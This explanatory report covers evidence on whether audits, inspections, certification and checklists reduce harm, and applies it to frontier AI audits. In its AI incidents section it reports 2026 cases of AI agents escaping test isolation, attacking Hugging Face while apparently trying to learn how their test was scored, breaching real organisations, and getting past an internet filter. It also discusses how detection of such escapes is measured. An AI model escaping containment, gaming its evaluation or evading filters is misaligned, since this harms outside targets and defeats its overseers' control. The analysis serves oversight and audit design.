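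The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) later ran a federal programme that allowed a randomised comparison. It targeted workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate and often chose which to inspect by lottery. Without the lottery, regression to the mean would have made the inspections look more effective than they were. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work than those not picked. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

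The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection because inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces picked and later visited 24% of those not picked. Adjusting for the missed visits alone raises the estimate to 4%, or 0.8 injuries avoided per inspection. A crude adjustment for both problems gives about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) also used randomly allocated OSHA inspections and estimated a 9% reduction, or 2.4 serious injuries avoided per inspection over five years. These differences suggest that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method and period. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even the estimate of 0.8 implies a cost of roughly $4,250 for each injury avoided.

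These were enforcement inspections of dangerous workplaces. They are good evidence that a visit from someone with legal powers can reduce injuries, but they don't show that a private auditor who reads the safety manual would have the same effect.

A comparison between two equally large groups needs about 1,500 injuries in the group without the control to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, and about 50 to have the same chance of detecting a halving. Very few companies have enough injuries in their own records to tell whether an audit reduced injuries by 9%.

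### Are certified firms safer?

OHSAS 18001, introduced in 1999, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for the newer ISO 45001. Outside auditors certified that a firm had the processes the standard required. Because firms chose whether to seek certification, those that did may have been safer or more dangerous than others to begin with. This selection effect can make certification appear to reduce risk when it does not.

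Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 Danish workplaces that obtained certificates with 12,297 that did not. Three years after certification, the certified workplaces had a 15% lower risk of a severe accident. That figure alone doesn't show that certification works, because their risk was already 14% lower two years before certification. Safer firms may have chosen to apply, or firms may have made real improvements while preparing for the auditor, but the data don't show which. Measuring the benefit of preparation would require figures from before each firm decided to apply.

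In the United States, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, also found that safer sites sought certification. They matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones, compared the changes over time, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

Spanish firms showed the opposite kind of selection. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms. Certified firms reported 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 at uncertified firms, a difference that could have been chance. But the rate of fatal accidents was almost 13 times as high at certified firms, at 0.586 per 1,000 against 0.046. Certification was more common in industries with more accidents, where customers and regulators may put more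 pressure on firms to show that they take safety seriously, so the higher fatality rate does not show that certification causes deaths.

The American estimate is the most encouraging and deserves some weight, because it compares changes within sites rather than just comparing certified sites with the rest. But matching only accounts for recorded differences. A company that seeks a certificate may have just hired a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway. The outcomes also differ, since the American figure covers all recorded injuries and illnesses, while the Danish study counted severe accidents. However, the Danish study found no fall in the wider category of reportable accidents either. On this evidence, a buyer could reasonably treat a certificate as a weak sign that an American or Danish supplier is safer than average. There is less evidence that the certificate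 made the supplier safer. ISO 45001 may do better, but none of these studies tested it.

### Hospital accreditation

Hospitals raise the same problem, with the added difficulty that medical care tends to improve over time. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation, fewer of their heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days. The paper notes that this doesn't establish a cause, and better drugs or faster ambulances could produce the same pattern.

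*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of accreditation and patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none found overall harm. These counts can overstate the benefit, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Some of the positive studies also compare hospitals that follow the standards closely to hospitals that don't. A well-run hospital will probably do better at both compliance and medicine, even if compliance doesn't improve its medicine.

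Comparisons between accreditors have found little difference in patient outcomes. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) studied 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited and the rest reviewed through state inspections. It found no evidence that patients do better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, than at those accredited by a competitor. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared the Joint Commission with one of those competitors, DNV, on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such difference by luck is about 71%.

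Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is reasonable, since a program shouldn't be judged on outcomes it was never meant to affect. But accreditors would need to name the intended outcomes before the results come in. Otherwise, they can dismiss any disappointing result by saying the study measured the wrong thing.

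When the risk is measured also matters, because a first-year gain is a poor guide to what the fifth audit will achieve. *Understanding how and why audits work* (Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 85 papers on hospital audits and concluded that audits imposed from outside prompt improvement at first, but that the improvement levels off. A group of participants in such audits said this happened after about three years.

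### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items for the team to go through at set points in an operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. Complications fell from 11.0% of operations to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist.

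Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after the checklist was introduced at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

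The Ontario checklists may still have reduced deaths, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. But that interval rules out anything like the near-halving at the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients were at lower risk overall, partly because many had minor procedures such as eye surgery, but that doesn't explain the difference in results. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate began at 1.71%, slightly above the starting rate in the WHO study, and fell only to 1.58%.

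Ontario's hospitals may have filled in the surgical checklist without changing how their teams worked. After June 2010 they reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but the province had not required team training. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014), Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the compliance figures. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. Much of that difference probably came from selection, since a team rushing to save a dying patient may skip the form.

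The original result may also have overstated the checklist's effect. The eight hospitals volunteered and knew researchers were watching. People often work more carefully when observed, which is also one explanation for the lower death rate reported in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*. The checklist study had no comparison group, and Urbach and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that no randomised controlled trial had shown the checklist to work.

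Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a 2019 study of Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms after hospitals adopted the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend, which makes general medical progress a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall.

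I think a checklist probably helps when it changes how surgical team members talk to each other and check their work, and does little when a hospital only has to report using it.

 Either way, Ontario's 98% compliance rate would have been a poor leading indicator, because it reached its ceiling while deaths barely moved.

An organisation with many sites can avoid some of this uncertainty by introducing a new control at randomly chosen sites first and comparing them with the sites still waiting. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat have also randomised the rules for environmental auditors.

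### AI incidents as evidence

Frontier AI developers have no comparable outcome studies, but they did have incidents in 2026. An incident can be strong evidence about whether a control works, particularly when the developer had said or assumed that the control would prevent such an incident.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

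Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In both companies' cases, people had relied on the test environment to keep the models away from real targets.

One such breach disproves a claim that isolation always holds. An auditor should find out what evidence the last assessment used to accept that claim. If the assessor relied on a network diagram, every other control accepted because of a diagram should be rechecked. If someone tried to get out and failed, the auditor needs to know why that attempt missed the route the agents found. Closing the route is only part of the repair. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India.

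The incidents alone can't show how often isolation fails, because calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable test runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. The 700 agents were communicating with one another, so they are not 700 independent failures. Both companies' July disclosures concerned hacking tests, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would attack someone during ordinary office work.

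The number of known incidents also depends on how well the developer can detect them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's earliest breach happened about three months before the company disclosed it. A record with no known incidents in May would therefore have been weak evidence that nothing was wrong. If a developer detects only half of its incidents, it needs twice as many years without a detected incident to support the same claim. If it searches its old logs more thoroughly after a breach, the count may rise while the risk is falling.

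A developer can measure its detection rate by staging harmless escapes without telling the people who monitor the system. Suppose the monitors catch 12 of 20 staged escapes, or 60%, and record six real ones over the same period. The best estimate of the true number of real escapes is then 6 / 0.6 = 10, and the uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of roughly seven to 17. The measured rate may not apply to kinds of escape the team never thought to stage, such as agents setting up their own message board.

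## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

A test or an injury count is useful only if the auditor reports it accurately. In most audit markets, the organisation under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to one who doesn't. The effect of this conflict of interest is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know what the auditor should have reported. The researchers who randomised the rules for auditors in Gujarat dealt with this by having someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

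### Pollution audits at a discount

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke. The firm then sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

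On paper, the system already had several safeguards that people often propose for auditors. Team members needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

Plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the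 audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but they lost.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took the plants that needed an audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half of them for new rules. The final sample had 473 plants, mostly textile factories, with 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

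- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Fixed pay from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the report said. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the places where auditors had taken readings and measured the same pollutants again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
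- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still audited under the old rules. Nobody had told the auditors there that this might happen, so the comparison shows how accurate ordinary audits were.

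### Readings just below the limit

The law limited airborne particles from boilers to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% exceeded it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings fell in the same range and 59% exceeded the limit.

A cluster just below a limit can arise without cheating, if plants clean up only as much as the law requires or if the regulator set the limit at a level most plants already met. But then the back-checks would have found the same cluster, and they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Some auditors had apparently written down a safe-looking number without measuring, even for clean plants, because a real measurement would have cost more.

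Under the old rules, 84.5% of the auditors' readings across all the pollutants met the legal limit, compared with 55.7% of the back-checks. The new rules cut this gap from about 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more violations at plants that hadn't hired them than at plants that had, so the improvement can't be explained by better auditors joining the new scheme.

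Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, independent measurements showed that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The estimated average reduction also depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine.

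Plants had a reason to care whether audit reports were truthful, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. If the regulator had gone on ignoring the audits, making them more accurate would probably have changed little.

### Which part did the work?

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would not have worked alone. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally repeats their measurements. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. If the fee is less than the cost of measuring, an honest auditor loses money.

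Two findings suggest that pay for accuracy and back-checks each had some effect of their own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations exactly when pay for accuracy began. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. Neither finding comes from the random assignment, and the researchers call the second one tentative. A regulator who copies only the cheapest part of the package shouldn't expect the full result.

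The number of audits also affects how well back-checks deter cheating. Suppose an auditor falsifies 15 audits in a year, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check that would expose it. The chance of getting caught at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. An auditor of AI developers might do only three audits a year, and the chance of getting caught after falsifying all three would be 49%. To bring it back to 96%, an overseer would have to back-check about two-thirds of the audits.

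### Audits that depend on judgement

A back-checker can verify an auditor's chimney reading by putting a probe into the same chimney, but no instrument can measure whether a safety committee is independent enough or whether a residual risk is acceptable. Two honest experts may disagree about both.

The conflict of interest still applies to such audits. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit rating agencies, which judge whether borrowers will repay. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings differed more when the first seemed to have more business at stake. In observational work on supply-chain factories, Short and Toffel also found that auditors reported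 fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment.

An auditor's judgement may be easier to distort than a measurement. Someone has to invent a number to report a false pollution reading, but an auditor who gives a client the benefit of the doubt may be sincere. Some psychologists argue that auditors closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial however hard they try.

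I expect random assignment and fixed pay to carry over best, because they remove a reason to please the client in any kind of audit. Paying for accuracy is riskier. If an auditor's bonus depends on agreeing with a second reviewer, the auditor has a reason to guess what the reviewer will think, and both may miss the same danger.

An overseer can reduce the problem by checking the parts of an audit that have a right answer separately from the parts that depend on judgement. A back-checker can rerun 200 requests to an AI filter, or check whether the interviews in the audit report took place. For the judgements, a second team can examine the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion. The overseer should ask both teams to explain any large difference rather than automatically punish the one in the minority.

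An overseer can also test auditors by planting faults. Rahman (2012), a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests secretly changing something and seeing whether the person responsible reports it. This would have been awkward to do in a factory chimney, but in a test copy of an AI system, an overseer could weaken one safeguard and change one log entry, then see whether the auditor finds them. An auditor who misses both may be careless, unskilled or too short of time, and should have to find out which before auditing anyone else.

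### Who could pay for AI audits

The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the auditor and who paid. These are separate decisions, so a developer could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. The table lists the main funding sources.

| Who pays | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Quick to arrange, and needs no new law | The auditor wants to be hired again |
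| Developers, through a pooled levy | The fee doesn't depend on pleasing one company | Someone needs the power to collect the money, set fees and assign auditors |
| An insurer | It loses money if the auditor misses a danger | It cares mainly about losses it has agreed to cover |
| Government | The auditor has no client to keep | It has to compete with AI companies for staff, and political priorities change |
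| Philanthropy | It can start at once, without the developer's money | Donors can leave or have interests of their own, and may not fund routine work for decades |

Paying the auditor up front partly fixes the problem with the first arrangement. In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to be paid this way. Up-front payment makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee for a rating it dislikes, but the client can still take its next rating, and the fee for it, to another agency.

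Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because a false report can cost them money, but the policy limit caps their loss. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a disaster causes $50 billion of harm, the insurer bears 2% of that harm. It therefore has far less reason to pay for a thorough audit than the people who might suffer the other 98%. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that requires a demanding audit may lose a developer to a rival.

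A pooled levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. The levy should pay for the time the work takes, because a flat fee would reward auditors for doing as little as possible when a developer is complicated to audit. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Choosing at random makes little difference if there are only four auditors and all of them depend on the same developer for work or access.

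### Rules for auditors, and someone to enforce them

Accreditation keeps out people who lack the skills or equipment for the work, but in Gujarat accredited auditors still made up their readings. It can also end up limiting the work to established firms. That would be a particular problem in AI, where someone who has never worked as an auditor may find an important new way to test a model.

Rotation makes an auditor less dependent on one client, but each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems. If that takes two months and the auditor spends six months a year on the audit, changing auditors every year uses a third of the audit time on learning, and changing every three years uses a ninth. Gujarat's three-year limit evidently wasn't enough to make auditors independent, since the plant still chose the next firm. The choice of individual auditor may also matter, because Short and Toffel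 found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before. Rotating individuals within the firm would address this and let the firm keep its notes.

A cooling-off period stops someone from auditing a former employer, or joining a client, for a set time. The lead auditor should probably have one, since they might otherwise be lenient with a future employer. But many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, so a long ban for everyone could leave the audit team without the skills it needs. The team could instead consult such people on technical questions without giving them a say in its conclusions.

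Someone has to enforce all these rules. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Duflo and colleagues note that the board decides who may do these audits, investigates firms and sets fines. Three former heads of the securities regulator wanted the law to require auditor rotation, but the proposal failed.

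The board's inspectors review a selection of past audits and regularly find some in which the firm signed off without enough evidence. They tend to pick riskier audits, so the share with problems isn't a failure rate for the whole profession. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But the inspections do find weak work that clients had no reason to complain about.

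An equivalent body for AI could collect the levy, draw the auditors and run the back-checks. Giving one body all three jobs would also make it worth capturing, and developers would want friendly people on its board. Auditors would hesitate to criticise the body that gives them work. Publishing the back-check results for each audit firm would help outsiders notice if the overseer was lenient with some of them.

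### The 2026 pledges

Frontier developers had been choosing their outside evaluators case by case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described external assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

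METR, a non-profit that relies on donations, took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI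 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. All three disputed OpenAI's explanation. Korbak believed he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denied this. It told the Wall Street Journal that its investigation had confirmed the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a statement reproduced in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside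 evaluators.

The public statements don't contain enough detail to settle who is right. A company may have good reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private, and it has to be able to act against people who leak secrets. But employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an auditor as little as possible. The researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, said their former colleagues had already become afraid.

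An auditor can lower this risk by agreeing in writing with the developer beforehand on what employees may discuss. The agreement could also require the developer to promptly tell the auditor and a board committee if it removes someone who has been helping with the audit.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

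| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which the model learns from rewards |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

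Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's six weeks on site. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

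Refusing a fee removes one reason for Transluce to please OpenAI, but it still has others. The two intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't agreed the details, so Transluce could lose that work if it annoys OpenAI. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which should make any pressure easier to spot. It also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

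The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but thezvi still thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Helping to debug a training run does seem closer to consulting than to auditing. The work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an outside opinion on whether they are safe.

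Critics mostly objected to OpenAI's control over the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained that OpenAI in many cases approves team members and can choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to contact the assessors this way after the October dismissals.

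OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The first point is fair, and OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outsiders in before any law required it to. Its protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But two months earlier Altman had promised something much closer to an employee's access, and a lack of standards doesn't explain why the pilots offer less.

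OpenAI's arrangement has a more basic weakness than the arrangement in Gujarat, because OpenAI chose all four of its assessors and agreed the scope with each. As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assigned auditor would probably have checked that first. OpenAI could get some of the benefit of a back-check by having two of the assessors examine the same training run separately and letting the board committee compare their findings.

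The scope was in dispute again within three weeks. Apollo Research's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), had described six people working for four months across training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't say where Meinke made the remark or include a reply from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Apollo negotiated the right to explain its working conditions in public, and its reports should show how much of the original plan was carried out.

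## Access to evidence and what the audit report may conclude

An auditor who sees only one part of one model's training can draw conclusions about that part, but has to take the company's word for anything they write about the rest of the company. Most readers of an audit report will look only at its conclusion, so the conclusion has to make clear what access the auditor had.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system can give serious help with cyberattacks, and an auditor then reports finding no evidence that it can. If the auditor's tests would have exposed the ability half the time, the regulator's estimate should fall to about 11%. If they would have exposed it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 2%. An auditor needs less access to show that the system can produce a working attack, because one example is enough, however little else the auditor saw.

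Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might see into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and control designs), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and test results). The first two come mostly from documents, so an auditor also needs the other two to check whether a control is in place and works when challenged.

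### What accountants promise

Financial auditing has two standard levels of assurance. A review of a company's half-year accounts usually gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly asks managers questions and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. An audit of the annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor tests controls, checks balances with outsiders such as banks, and then states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

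Many people read more into that opinion than the auditor meant. They may take it to mean that the managers are honest or that the company will survive the year. But auditors work from samples, and a well-hidden fraud can get past a competent auditor. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects and what auditors deliver. Clearer wording helps narrow the gap when people expect something no audit could provide, but not when the auditor did poor work or the auditing standard requires too little.

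The gap is likely to be wider for AI safety audits, because few readers know what such an audit normally includes. Readers can easily take "an outside body reviewed the safety report" to mean "an outside body found the model safe".

### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier AI developer. The table gives each level's main features, along with the group's judgment at the time of its feasibility and cost.

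| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can't rule out | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, a few interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
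| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the developer's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, and any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Tampered monitoring tools, collusion, compromised hardware | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
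| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice access to sites, for several separate teams | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked test results but assumes the company isn't actively lying. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor expects a rich and determined cheat, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping an AI safety agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They regard AAL-4 as infeasible today. Both of the later dates depend on large investments starting soon.

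The costs and dates are rough guesses, and several of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits. A single level can also hide an uneven audit, since an auditor may read the confidential safety case, as at AAL-2, but interview hardly anyone. A report that gives a level should therefore also list what access the auditor had for each main conclusion.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

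An audit can be accurate about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

**Portfolio blindness** means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters were off on platforms that contractors used, which the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered. The gap lasted eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic afterwards raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". An auditor who tested only the public product during those months could have correctly reported that its filter worked.

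Configuration drift makes a correct audit result out of date. For example, an auditor might test an assistant in June, and the developer might then loosen its filter for some customers in July.

**Non-compositional safety** means that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model may refuse to plan a cyberattack but carry out each step when another program sends the steps one at a time. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies. A test of one part therefore shouldn't replace a test of the whole system. In April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update*, a risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to the changelog, Anthropic clarified three days later that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

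**Boundary mismatch** occurs when a developer has good security in one place and poor security in another. For example, it may guard its public service well but poorly protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the service's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

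To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems. Records of computing use, for example, may reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. One audit needn't cover all of this, but the auditors should state what they left out.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, contrary to its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant weaknesses in code or poison the data used to train later models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous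 goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

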